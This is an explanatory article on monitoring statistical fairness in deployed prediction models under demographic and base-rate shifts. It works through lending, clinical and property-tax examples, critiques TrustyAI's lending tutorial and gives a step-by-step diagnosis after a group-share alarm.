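Real populations seldom fit the line exactly. Taturyan and colleagues trained models on survey data about Californians' incomes and applied them to 11 other states with different shares of white residents. They designed their own method to keep the overall rate of favourable predictions near a target whatever the racial mix, and in every state it stayed closer to the target than the alternatives did. The rate still varied, which the researchers attribute to the states differing in more than their racial mix. Two other methods,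 which limit the gap between groups but do not hold the overall rate near a target, gave rates below the target in states with a high share of white residents. The researchers conclude that limiting the gap does not by itself keep the overall rate from drifting.

A change in the mix of patients can also make a sound model look broken. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts and attempts. In its first year, about one in 19 of the patients it flagged was a true case. In February 2021 the rate fell to one in 136, after the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kind of patients the hospital had screened from the start, the rate was still about one in 22.

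These groups are clinical, not demographic, but the arithmetic is the same. Even if no other flagged patient was a true case, the original kind of patient could make up only about a sixth of those flagged (22/136). An engineer who saw only the total might have retrained a model that was working as well as before for the original kind of patient. The hospital would still have to decide whether screening 136 people to find one case is worth the effort.

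### Four cases with numbers

Group shares and fairness can change separately, which gives four cases. Suppose a model approves 80 percent of applicants who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default. Suppose also that 30 percent of applicants would repay, which is far fewer than at a real lender but keeps the arithmetic short. The approval rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Women are 20 percent of the training data, and all the other figures are the same for both sexes unless a case changes them.

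| | Women's share, live | SPD before | SPD after | Gap in true-positive rates after | Overall approval before | Overall approval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch without bias | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Mismatch with an old bias | 0.6 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.30 | 0.362 | 0.326 |
| Mismatch with a new bias | 0.6 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.20 | 0.380 | 0.344 |
| Bias without mismatch | 0.2 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.380 | 0.476 |

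Demographic mismatch can occur without model bias. The lender advertises in a magazine read mostly by women, and the new applicants are similar to the earlier ones. Women's share of applicants triples, which would set off any of the alarms in the previous section. But the model still approves 38 percent of applicants of each sex, as it always has, and is equally accurate for both.

**Mismatch with an old bias.** Here the model approves only half of the women who would repay, so women's approval rate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.29. The 9-point gap existed on the first day, when perhaps nobody measured it, and the advertisement does not widen it. But the model now refuses 90 creditworthy women per 1,000 applicants, up from 30. A lender that investigates the alarm will find a real problem, but the problem existed before the alarm and the new mix did not cause it.

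**Mismatch with a new bias.** The model treated men and the earlier women equally well. The additional women come through a scheme for mothers returning to work. Career gaps predicted default in the training data, so the model approves only half of the women from the scheme who would repay. Of every 1,000 applicants, 200 are women like the earlier applicants and 400 are women from the scheme. Women's true-positive rate is now (200 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.5)/600 = 0.60, and their approval rate is 0.32. The change in women's features caused the gap, and the change in their share of applicants is only a sign of it.

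The overall approval rate falls by 3.6 points whether the bias is old or new, so the calculation from totals gives a gap of −0.09 both times. This is correct for the old bias, but the true gap for the new one is −0.06, and it was zero before. A lender with only totals could not tell whether its model had always been unfair to women or had just become so.

**Bias without mismatch.** Women's share stays at 0.2, but a local factory that employs mostly men starts hiring again, and the fraction of men who would repay rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The model now approves 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50 percent of men and still 38 percent of women. The disparate impact ratio is 0.76, below the customary threshold of 0.8. This is the largest approval gap of the four cases, but a monitor that only counts men and women would not detect any change.

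Whether the model in the last case is biased depends on the measure. Its false positive and false negative rates are still the same for men and women, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it fails demographic parity, and it also fails predictive parity because 80 percent of the men it approves would repay, compared with 63 percent of the women.

### How far a change in base rates excuses a gap

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves the general results behind the last case. As long as P(X | Y, A) stays constant, equalized odds holds after the change if it held before, even if group shares change at the same time. Approval rates do move, however, because with a base rate of p

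approval rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.6, so a rise of 0.2 in men's base rate raises their approval rate by 0.12. A model that better separates good borrowers from bad has a larger TPR − FPR, so its approval rates move more for the same change in base rate. A perfect model would have produced a gap of 0.20.

The paper also proves that a useful model can keep equal approval rates through a change in base rates only by coincidence. The change in each group's base rate, multiplied by that group's TPR − FPR, has to be the same for both groups. If the model separates good from bad borrowers twice as well among men as among women, women's base rate would have to rise by 0.2 when men's rises by 0.1. A lender with a legal duty to keep approval rates equal should therefore expect to adjust its thresholds from time to time, even if it makes no mistakes.

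The paper's experiments on simulated data agree with the algebra. The gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 however much the base rates moved, while the approval gap grew from almost zero to more than 0.2. But the researchers built the data to keep P(X | Y, A) constant, so the experiments do not show how often this holds for real changes.

There is reason to doubt that layoffs would. Suppose that 50 of 100 women would repay, and a model approves 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others. Then 20 of the women who would have repaid lose their jobs after applying and default. Their applications are unchanged, so the model still approves 16 of them. The false-positive rate rises from 10/50 = 0.20 to 26/70 = 0.37, and equalized odds no longer holds if men's rates have stayed the same. Women's approval rate does not change. This is the reverse of what the theorem gives, and it happens because the layoffs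 changed the outcomes but not the features.

A change in base rates may also account for only part of a gap. The researchers resampled Adult, the census dataset, to give its two groups different base rates, and applied an unadjusted model. The approval gap was 0.216 with base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, and still 0.149 with base rates of 0.20 and 0.25. If the model had made errors at the same rates in both groups, the second gap could not have exceeded 0.05, the difference between the base rates. At least 10 of the 15 percentage points must therefore come from unequal error rates. The researchers warn practitioners against using changes in base rates to dismiss fairness concerns that have other sources.

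### Surgery models over eleven years

The four cases are invented, so they cannot show how closely gaps follow the mix in practice. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used 1.7 million surgical cases from 2013 to 2023 to study three models for US military veterans. The models predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The researchers trained them on the 2013 cases and measured their performance every quarter from 2014, by sex and, for black and white patients, by race.

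Women's share of cases rose from 7.6 percent in 2013 to 11.5 percent in 2023. Black patients' share was 18.4 percent in 2013 and averaged 19.3 percent over the following ten years. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.018 for sex and 0.001 for race, both too low to require action under the customary thresholds.

The researchers also kept a second version of each model, which they recalibrated whenever its predicted risks moved too far from the actual rates across all patients. The table shows the change in the demographic mix alongside several of the gaps they tracked.

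| Groups and change in share | Gap | Original model | Model with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 7.6% to 11.5% | Accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| | Accuracy, death | Widened | Widened less |
| | Accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable difference from the original |
| | Calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and larger than the original's in later years |
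| Black patients, 18.4% to 19.3% | Accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Remained |
| | Accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |

If only the shares of women and men had changed, the accuracy gap between them would have stayed constant in all three models. Overall accuracy would have risen by at most half a percentage point, because women's share rose by 3.9 points and the models were initially 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men. Instead, accuracy fell over time for both sexes in all three models and the gaps changed, so something must have changed within the groups.

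The racial comparison supports the same conclusion. The pneumonia and readmission models scored the same patients, so the racial mix changed in the same way for both. In the pneumonia model, accuracy fell faster for black patients than for white patients. In the readmission model, the racial gap hardly changed, even though that model's overall performance changed the most. The change in racial mix therefore does not explain why the two models' results differed.

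The study does not establish the cause. Heart failure, kidney failure and complicated high blood pressure became more common among patients after 2013, and tobacco use became less common. Readmissions fell from 9.3 to 7.3 percent of cases, and the pandemic disrupted outcomes in 2020. Any of these changes could have affected some groups more than others.

Davis and colleagues use the term "fairness drift" for a change of this kind in a gap after deployment, and their results show that its direction depends on the measure. In the pneumonia model, the difference in accuracy between women and men grew while the difference in calibration shrank. The calibration difference shrank because predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about as reliable for women, so women did not benefit from the change.

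Higher accuracy also did not mean that the models served women better. At the start, the pneumonia model caught a smaller share of later pneumonia cases among women than among men, with a gap of about 18 percentage points. Fewer women than men had any of the three outcomes, so a model could be right about most women by always predicting that the outcome would not occur.

Updating improved the models' overall performance more than their fairness. Over ten years, the procedure recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. For readmission, this returned the accuracy gap between the sexes to roughly its starting size. For pneumonia, it improved calibration more for men than for women, which undid the earlier narrowing of the gap between them. This is to be expected when a procedure uses only overall performance and there are ten times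 as many men as women.

The findings are exploratory. The researchers tested many trends without formally correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1 percent to compensate. The updates were recalibrations, which adjust a model's predicted risks without retraining it. Still, a hospital that relied on PSI would have received no alarm over the eleven years, even though several gaps grew in that time.

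### Assessed values that stood still

In the surgery study, patients and medical care changed together, and there were new predictions each quarter. Liu's study of Cook County property taxes is cleaner in one respect, because assessed values normally stay fixed between revaluations.

Liu measures unfairness by how the ratio of assessed value to sale price varies with price. In 2017 the slope in the southern suburbs was −0.46 on a logarithmic scale, so a home that sold for half as much as another had an assessed value and a tax bill about 38 percent higher relative to its price. By 2020, before the next revaluation, the slope was −0.38 and the difference was about 30 percent. These slopes overstate the unfairness because some homes sell for unusually little by chance and then look over-assessed, which produces a negative slope even if the county is right on average. The change between years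 is more informative than the slope in a single year.

Almost all of the change in slope came from differences between neighbourhoods, as expected when prices rise fastest in the cheap ones. The slope across neighbourhoods of different price levels went from −0.23 to −0.05, while the slope among homes in the same neighbourhood barely changed.

Because each year's figures cover only the homes that sold, part of the change could reflect a different mix of homes. To check, Liu followed homes that sold more than once. By 2022, those in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods had reached 2.5 times their 2015 price, compared with 1.4 times in the most expensive fifth. Rising prices therefore contributed to the change in the slope, although Liu does not determine exactly how much came from prices and how much from the mix of homes.

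In the notation of the first section, the prediction Ŷ stayed fixed while the outcome Y, the price, changed faster in some groups than in others. The invariance argument does not apply, because P(X, Y | A) was no longer constant. Here the drift made the system fairer. If prices had risen faster in expensive neighbourhoods, the same frozen values would have become less fair.

In 2021 the county revalued Chicago with a new machine-learning model, and the slope improved from −0.39 with the old values to −0.20 with the new ones on the same sales. In its next revaluation, in 2023, it used the same kind of model in the southern suburbs, and the slope worsened from −0.39 to −0.43. Liu's explanation is that the model had learned from years when prices rose fastest in cheap neighbourhoods, and that this growth stalled just as the new values took effect, leaving the values there too high. This probably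 explains only part of the difference from Chicago, but it shows that recent data can be out of date on the day a model goes into use.

The southern suburbs also provide a real example of an overall figure hiding changes within groups. After the 2023 revaluation, average error was 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points lower than after the 2020 one in each of the five neighbourhood tiers. The overall error was still 26.6 percent, because the cheapest tier, where errors are largest, had grown from 21 to 28 percent of sales. Someone monitoring only the overall figure would have concluded that the new values were no more accurate in any tier.

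The housing boom was unusual, but a lending model's accuracy can also change for one group and not another in other periods while the lender's records of applicants and decisions look steady, and the lender will find out only when it learns who repaid.

### Why a mismatch still justifies an investigation

Even if a change in the mix is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in fairness, a lender has reason to monitor the mix, mainly because the two changes often have a common cause. A new branch, a rival's closure or a partnership with an online shop that brings in more women also tends to bring in women with different jobs, incomes and credit histories. A purely demographic shift, in which more women apply and they are all like the earlier ones, is convenient for proofs but probably uncommon. For example, when the hospital extended its suicide-risk model, the new patients differed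 from the earlier ones.

How much an alarm should worry the lender depends on how often the two kinds of change occur together. Suppose that the applicants within some group change materially in one month out of 20. The alarm on group shares goes off in 60 percent of those months and in 10 percent of all others. After an alarm, the chance that there has been a change within a group is

0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

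The alarm has raised the chance of a change within groups from 5 to 24 percent, which easily justifies spending an afternoon on the approval rates of men and women. But about three in four alarms would occur without such a change, so an alarm alone is not enough reason to announce that the model is biased. In a month without an alarm, the chance is still about 2 percent. If the alarm went off equally often in months with and without such a change, the chance would stay at 5 percent whether or not it went off. These rates are invented, but a lender that records its alarms and what it found can estimate its own.

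The other reason applies even when the new applicants are just like the old ones. A group that was small in the training data was usually small in the test data too, so estimates of how well the model works for that group are imprecise. The surgery study's first test had about 34,000 cases, but only some 2,600 were women, of whom probably fewer than 30 died. The share of deaths that the model correctly predicted seemed to be 8.6 percentage points higher among women than among men. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher, so the test could not show which sex the model worked better for.

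This uncertainty has little effect on the average while few women apply. When their share grows by half, as it did for the veterans, 50% more women depend on a figure that the developers never measured properly. An old bias like the one in the second case can persist for years in this situation. The growth that sets off the alarm also provides the cases that the first test lacked, so the lender can now measure what it previously had to assume. It can compare approval rates within weeks, but it has to wait until loans fall due to compare true-positive and false-positive rates, and it will never see the outcomes of the applicants it refused.

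## A worked case with two loan models

In TrustyAI's lending tutorial, the applicants change in the same way for two models, which respond very differently. The "real world" applicants come from files its makers prepared in advance, so the tutorial doesn't show how often such a change happens or how much harm it does. But TrustyAI published enough figures for a reader to check its conclusions, and the figures don't fully support some of them.

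### Two models and one stream of applicants

The user plays an engineer at a lender with two candidate neural networks, Alpha and Beta, which predict whether a borrower will default. Both use the same 11 facts: income, age, length of employment, number of children, family size, and whether the applicant owns a car, owns property, has a partner, has a job, lives with parents, and identifies as male. "Women" here means everyone with a 0 in that last field.

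The engineer sends the training data through both models, and the software records about 2,250 predictions from each. The engineer then schedules two kinds of chart. One shows the statistical parity difference (SPD) over up to 5,000 recent cases. The other shows the averages of the male field and the default predictions over the last 250 cases. The engineer then sends eight files of simulated applicants and watches how the charts change.

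| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| SPD on the training data | −0.003 | 0.028 |
| SPD after the simulated applicants | about 0.09 | −0.274 |
| Share of men in the training data | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |
| Share of men among recent applicants, at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Recent applicants predicted to default, at the end | about 25% | 100% |

Alpha stays within the customary bounds of −0.1 and 0.1, while Beta ends far outside them.

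If 450 of the 2,250 training cases were women, chance alone would give an SPD a standard error of up to 0.026, so neither model's training SPD is clearly different from zero. Open Data Hub's *Overview of monitoring your AI systems*, a newer version of the tutorial, shows July 2024 results of 0.0031 for Alpha and 0.0291 for Beta, although its text still gives the old figures. A fixed model should produce the same SPD on the same data, so the recorded cases or the models probably differed between the runs. The change is too small to affect the comparison.

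Retellings can easily omit the word "simulated". Red Hat's training page *Monitoring Data Science Models* shows the same chart as an example of how two models differ once deployed in the real world. Someone who read only that page could wrongly conclude that Beta had turned away real women.

### Which group a negative SPD puts at a disadvantage

By Red Hat's definition, SPD here is the women's rate of favourable predictions minus the men's. Open Data Hub and AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, subtract in the same order. TrustyAI's *Bias metrics* mentions the privileged group first when describing the difference, but also explains that a negative value means the unprivileged group is disadvantaged. Fairo's *Parity Difference*, the documentation for a different tool, reverses the subtraction, so a negative value there means the unprivileged group did better.

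The explanation TrustyAI's software prints next to each result doesn't match Red Hat's definition of SPD. For Beta's training SPD of 0.028, it gives the men's rate as 2.8 percentage points higher than the women's, but by Red Hat's definition the women's rate was higher. For Alpha's −0.003, it describes the men's rate as "-0.296764 percentage points lower". The double negative is literally correct, but most readers will ignore the minus sign and wrongly conclude that the men's rate was lower.

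Beta predicted default for every simulated applicant, and all of them were women, so adding them to the window could only lower the women's rate. SPD fell from 0.028 to −0.274 when they were included. The software must therefore subtract the men's rate from the women's, as in the definition, so the sentence is wrong.

The mistake is harmless when the training SPD is close to zero. At −0.274, however, the same wording would suggest that men were at a 27-point disadvantage, and an engineer who relied on it might change the model to favour them.

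The engineer can also reverse the sign by accident. The models' output field is called "Will Default?", so the favourable value is 0. Someone used to outputs where 1 is good might enter 1 instead, and Beta's final SPD would then appear as 0.274.

The "ratio" of 0.8 between men and others is a share, as the first section explained, so the training data included about 450 women, not the 1,250 that a true ratio would give. TrustyAI also describes the women as 27 percent less likely to get a favourable prediction from Beta, but the gap is 27 percentage points. If a model gave favourable predictions to 34 percent of men and 7 percent of women, the gap would be 27 points, and women would be about 80 percent less likely to get one.

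### Why the change in shares does not explain Beta

Both models received the same applicants, so any alarm based on group shares would have gone off for both at the same time. An engineer who saw only the share of men could not have predicted which model would go outside the bounds.

TrustyAI correctly treats the fall from 0.8 to 0 as a strong sign that the training data did not match the live data, because by the invariance argument in the previous section, a fixed model would have kept making favourable predictions for women at the same rate if the women in the live data had resembled those in the training data. TrustyAI adds that this mismatch is "very likely to indicate poor or biased model performance", which doesn't follow.

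The published figures imply that Beta predicted repayment for at least 30 percent of the women in the training data. In the final window, the women's predicted repayment rate was 27.4 points below the men's. Since the women's rate can't be less than 0, the men's rate must have been at least 27.4 percent. These men all came from the training data, where the women's rate was 2.8 points above the men's.

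The model predicted default for all of the last 250 simulated applicants. If these women had been a random sample of women like those in the training data, the chance of this result would have been below 1 in 10^38. They must have differed from the women in the training data in at least one of the ten other features.

Alpha's results support this. Its SPD rose from −0.003 to 0.09 while the men in the comparison stayed the same, so its rate for the new women must have been at least 9 percentage points higher than its rate for the training women. The same change in applicants led one model to rate women as safer and the other to rate them as much riskier.

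The tutorial doesn't explain what changed. The women could have been younger or poorer, or the files could contain an error. For example, both models take age and length of employment in days, so if a file gave them in years, a 40-year-old's age would be entered as 40 days. Open Data Hub describes tests that compare each feature with the training data, but the lending tutorial doesn't include them.

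Open Data Hub suggests that Beta may have learned to expect a default from anyone who is not male. Beta cannot have learned a rule that simple, because it predicted repayment for at least three in ten women in the training data. It might have learned a narrower rule that harms only some women, such as treating short employment as a much worse sign for women than for men. If few of those women had short employment, such a rule would hardly affect the training SPD.

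Another possibility is that Beta would also have predicted default for men with the same features. The problem would then be how Beta handles, say, low incomes rather than how it handles women, and the remedy would be different. Because there were no men among the applicants, Beta's predictions alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### A window with men from one period and women from two

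Calculating SPD requires a favourable-prediction rate for men, and no men applied. The chart kept showing a value only because the 5,000-case window still contained the training data. The tutorial sends training cases through the models the same way as live ones, so the software counts both as recent cases.

In the final window, every man came from the training data, while the women came from both periods. Suppose the window contains W training women and L live women. Let r_W and r_L be their rates of favourable predictions, and r_M the rate for the training men. Then

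SPD = (W × r_W + L × r_L)/(W + L) − r_M

If f = L/(W + L) is the fraction of women in the window who are live applicants, this becomes

SPD = training SPD + f × (r_L − r_W)

As women apply during live use, f rises and the charted value moves away from the training value. Part of this movement comes from the number of applicants so far, and it would occur even if the model treated each new group the same as the last.

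For Beta, r_L is 0, so −0.274 = 0.028 − f × r_W, and f × r_W is about 0.302. To separate the two factors, the engineer needs the number of live applicants, which the tutorial does not give. The names of the training files run from 0 to 2250 in steps of 250, which suggests 250 cases per file. If the eight live files were the same size, there were 2,000 live applicants, and f = 2,000/2,450 = 0.82. That gives the following approximate rates of favourable predictions:

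| | Training men | Training women | Live women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 64% | 64% | 75% |
| Beta | 34% | 37% | 0% |

These rates are more informative than the final SPDs. Compared with the training men, the live women were 34 points worse off under Beta, although the chart showed a gap of only 27 points. Under Alpha they were 11 points better off, which is outside the customary bounds, but Alpha's chart stayed inside them.

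The assumed file size affects these rates, but the chart understates the gap at any size because the window always includes some women from the training data, whose rates were close to the men's. With 125 applicants in each file, the gaps would be 41 points for Beta and 13 for Alpha.

Red Hat suggests that a value between −0.1 and 0.1 may be due to other factors, such as sample size. Sample size cannot explain Alpha's 0.09, which is about six standard errors from zero with 2,000 live applicants. Alpha did produce different rates for the two groups, though the comparison is between women in the live data and men from an earlier period.

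The same assumptions are enough to reconstruct how the charts would move. The last two rows continue the stream beyond the tutorial's 2,000 applicants.

| Live applicants so far | Share of men, last 250 cases | Alpha's SPD | Beta's SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.003 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.038 | −0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.076 | −0.227 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.274 |
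| 4,000 | 0 | 0.105 | −0.324 |
| 5,000 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The share of men would fall below 0.75, the lower end of its ordinary range, after 16 applicants. Beta's SPD would pass −0.1 after about 240. A lender with 50 applications a day would therefore get the group-share alarm on the first day and the SPD alarm on the fifth, after Beta had predicted default for more than 200 women. However, the group-share alarm could not identify which model was failing.

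In the tutorial, the first and last files are only a few minutes apart, so the difference in speed hardly matters. For this lender, 2,000 applications would take 40 days. Alpha would stay within the bounds for all of them, then cross 0.1 about 1,300 applicants later, without any further change in the women or the model.

After 2,750 live applicants, the window is full, and each new case replaces an old one. If the training cases are in random order, 800 men remain after 4,000 live applicants and only 80 after 4,900, so the men's rate becomes less reliable. After 5,000, no men remain and SPD cannot be calculated. A program that recorded an empty group's rate as 0 would then give Beta, which predicts default for everyone, an SPD of 0, the best possible score.

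*Bias and Drift Monitoring*, a newer guide to the same software from another vendor, Alauda, tells users to upload training cases with the label TRAINING and collect live cases separately. The tests for changes in features can then compare the two sets. However, Alauda's example SPD request has no field for choosing between them, so users should check which cases their version uses to calculate SPD.

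If SPD used only live cases, it would have been undefined as soon as the window held only simulated applicants. That would have been more useful than a number between −0.1 and 0.1, because the engineer would have learned that there was no current group of men to compare the women with. The engineer could still have seen each group's rate, with the number of cases and the period they came from.

### What the engineer could conclude

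When the last file arrived, the engineer knew that the male field was 0 for each of the last 250 applicants. Before concluding that men had stopped applying, the engineer would have to rule out a broken field. If the web form had stopped sending the applicant's sex and the software stored the blank as 0, the chart would look the same. Some applicants recorded as women would then be men, and comparisons by sex would be meaningless until someone fixed the field.

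Whatever the reason for the zeros, these applicants also differed from the women in the training data in other features. The engineer had therefore checked the models' fairness on people unlike the ones they were now making predictions about, so the near-zero SPDs from training were now only weak evidence about either model.

Alpha and Beta also could not both be accurate. Alpha predicted repayment for about 75 percent of recent applicants and Beta for none, so they disagreed on about 75 percent of them. One model must be wrong in each of those cases, so at least one model was wrong about 37.5 percent or more of all recent applicants. The engineer can work this out before any loans fall due.

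The tutorial contains no outcomes for these applicants, so it can't show which model was in error. Beta's predictions are suspicious because lenders rarely receive hundreds of applications in a row from people who would all default. But if the new women were much poorer than the earlier ones, Alpha might be recommending many loans that they could not repay. Alpha's SPD cannot rule this out, because SPD doesn't use outcomes.

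For the same reason, the figures do not show that Beta discriminated against women compared with similar men. They do show that Beta would have rejected every recent applicant, all of whom its records listed as women. Even without an SPD, that would justify keeping Beta out of lending decisions while the engineer investigated, because a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot help decide who should get a loan.

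Alpha should not replace it automatically. Both models were only candidates, so the lender could send new applications to human loan officers until it knew what had changed. It could keep recording both models' predictions for those applications and compare them with what borrowers repaid.

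## Finding the cause after an alarm

The same alarm can have several causes, and each calls for a different response. A broken web form needs to be repaired, while a change in the women who apply may call for a new model. *CausalShift* (2026), which proposes a framework for handling changes in data, notes that organisations rarely diagnose the root cause before adapting the model.

Suppose that a lender trained its model on 10,000 records and then receives an alarm about its last 1,000 applicants.

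| | Training data | Live inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Approval rate, men | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Approval rate, women | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Approval rate, overall | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The lender should start with the cheapest checks and those on which the others depend.

| Step | Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stored records with their sources | A data fault |
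| 2 | Women with men in the same live period | A large current gap |
| 3 | Each group with its own training rate | A large change in a group's approvals |
| 4 | The overall rate with the rate expected from the new mix alone | The mix as the main cause |
| 5 | Errors by group, once outcomes arrive | Unequal default rates among approved applicants |
| 6 | Estimated base rates, before outcomes arrive | A changed base rate, under one assumption |
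| 7 | Errors at the same features in both periods | A changed relation between features and repayment |

### Checking the records

For each field, the lender compares the share of blanks, the codes and the range of values before and after the alarm. It should also check a few dozen stored records against the forms that applicants filled in. A jump on the day of a software update suggests a fault, although an advertising campaign that starts the same day can also cause a jump by changing who applies.

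Another check is to run a few hundred archived applications through the current system. If the scores match those on file, neither the model nor the code that prepares its inputs has changed. The check cannot reveal a fault in an earlier step, such as a form that no longer sends the applicant's sex.

The lender can often test a suspected fault by working out how it would change other figures. Suppose women still make up 20 percent of applicants, but the form has started to record half of the men as women. The recorded share of women would then be 60 percent, as in the alarm. Two-thirds of the applicants recorded as women would be men, so if the model does not use the sex field, the group's approval rate would be (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.70)/0.6 = 0.68. The actual rate is 0.45, so this fault cannot explain the alarm.

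Some faults are much harder to find. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points in a subgroup that made up 42 percent of patients. Their analysis pointed to the number of emergency visits, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the mismatch, differences in patients' features no longer caused a significant drop in any subgroup.

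Two fields can also have the same name but different meanings. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes an example in public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The loan amount on a rejected application is what the applicant asked for, but the amount on an issued loan may be smaller because the credit department sometimes reduced it. Comparing training data from issued loans with live applications could therefore show a rise in loan size even if applicants were asking for the same amounts as before.

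*CausalShift* starts with a data audit. The audit checks for inconsistent labels and unrepresentative samples, among other problems, and gives each a severity score. Later steps still run when a score is bad, but with a warning. That may be reasonable for a minor problem, but a lender with a broken sex field should stop the analysis, because every comparison between men and women depends on that field.

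### Comparing women and men in the same period

The model approved 270 of the 600 women and 280 of the 400 men, a gap of −0.25 in approval rates. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.31 to −0.19, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Both groups applied in the same weeks and the same model assessed them, which rules out differences between seasons or model versions as the cause.

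An interval that includes zero would be harder to interpret. With 400 men and 600 women, a test at the 5 percent level will detect a true gap of about 9 percentage points 80 percent of the time. With only 40 men, the gap would have to be about 21 points to be detected as often. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, measured each gap relative to the smallest one detectable for those groups, which raised the correlation between gap size and statistical significance from 0.56 to 0.78. A lender should report the smallest detectable gap along with any finding of "no significant difference".

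Audits of three or more groups often report only the largest gap between any two, which can mislead. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) compares three gender groups in synthetic data, with favourable rates of 25.8, 25.6 and 24.8 percent. The largest gap is 1.0 point, but its bootstrap interval runs from 0.5 to 5.4 points. The interval excludes zero only because the largest gap cannot be negative and random variation tends to increase it. The ordinary interval for women minus men runs from about −1.5 to 3.5 points, which gives no reason to suspect a difference.

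The same system requires at least 200 cases per group by default. With 200 cases and an approval rate near one half, the margin of error is still 7 percentage points either way.

Sometimes a group has almost disappeared from the applicant pool. If only six men apply and the model approves four, their true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. The lender should report that there are too few men for a comparison. It can include men who applied earlier, as long as it gives the dates, since those applicants may have been different.

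If the model takes sex as an input, the lender can also change that field and score the same women as if they were men. The engineer in the loan demonstration could have tested Beta this way. If the scores change, the model uses sex directly. The model might still be biased if they don't change, because it could be using other features that reveal a person's sex.

### Comparing each group with its own past

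A gap in the live data may already have been present on the training data. Here the women's approval rate was 5 points below the men's on the training data and is 25 points below on the live data, so 20 points of the gap are new. Allowing for chance, the women's rate fell by between 16 and 24 points, while any change in the men's rate was probably smaller than 5 points.

This rules out a pure demographic shift, under which a fixed model would still approve 65 percent of women. It also makes general causes such as a recession or a stricter threshold less likely, because they would normally have lowered the men's rate too.

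The comparison is valid only if both rates come from the same model with the same threshold. To get the training rate, the lender needs to run the model on the old records, because its predictions can differ from what loan officers decided at the time.

The training data may also be a poor baseline because it usually covers only people who got loans. Loan officers had already turned away the weakest applicants, so the model would approve a larger share of these borrowers than of applicants in general. Part of the 20-point fall in women's approval rate may therefore have been there on the model's first day of use. The men's steady rate makes this somewhat less likely, unless the officers had been stricter with women. The first few months of live applications would be a better baseline, if the lender kept them.

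### Separating the mix from changes within groups

The overall approval rate fell by 14 points, from 0.69 to 0.55. To find out how much of this came from the new mix, the lender applies the old approval rates to the new shares:

0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.67

The mix alone would have lowered the rate by 0.02. The remaining fall, from 0.67 to 0.55, came from changes within groups. With any number of groups, the two parts are

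mix effect = Σ (live share − training share) × training rate

within-group effect = Σ live share × (live rate − training rate)

The men's rate did not change, so the whole within-group effect of −0.12 comes from women: 0.6 × (0.45 − 0.65).

The answer depends on the order of the changes. If the lender changes the approval rates first and keeps the old mix, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.65.

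| Order | Mix effect | Within-group effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Approval rates first | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Average of both | −0.06 | −0.08 |

The results differ because the fall in women's approvals affects 60 percent of applicants under the new mix but only 20 percent under the old one. After an alarm about group shares, the first order is the most useful because it shows what would have happened if only the shares had changed. A report that gives just one pair of figures should say which order was used.

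The next step is to find out which women the model now refuses. Suppose it approves 75 percent of women who have worked for the same employer for at least two years and 15 percent of women who haven't. If the second group grew from a sixth of female applicants to half, the approval rate for women would fall from 65 to 45 percent, which would account for the entire change.

With many features, searching by hand would take too long. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search with a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions. At each question, the method compares the share of people who answered yes in each period. It switches these shares from their old values to their new ones in every possible order and averages each share's effect on the mean prediction across those orders. The average of both orders in the table above is the same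 calculation with two factors.

If the model is a single tree, the method explains the whole change. For a neural network, it builds a small tree that imitates the network, which leaves part of the change unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 differences between US states and years in census data. The unexplained part averaged less than 6 percent for every type of model.

How much the method explains, however, depends on the tree. On one diabetes dataset, a tree built in the usual way left 73 percent unexplained, compared with 8.1 percent for a tree designed for the task. A lender should check the unexplained percentage before trusting the rest of the explanation. The method also deals only with predictions. It could identify short employment as the reason for the refusals, but the lender would need repayment records to know whether those refusals were mistakes.

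### Repayment records arrive late and incomplete

Six months into a two-year loan, some borrowers have defaulted but few have finished repaying. If the lender counts only loans that have ended in default or full repayment, recent borrowers will look much worse than earlier ones. Women are about half of the recently approved applicants (270 of 550) but about a fifth of the earlier ones, so they would look worse than men even if they repaid equally well. The lender can avoid this by comparing loans at the same age, for example by counting defaults in the first six months of each loan.

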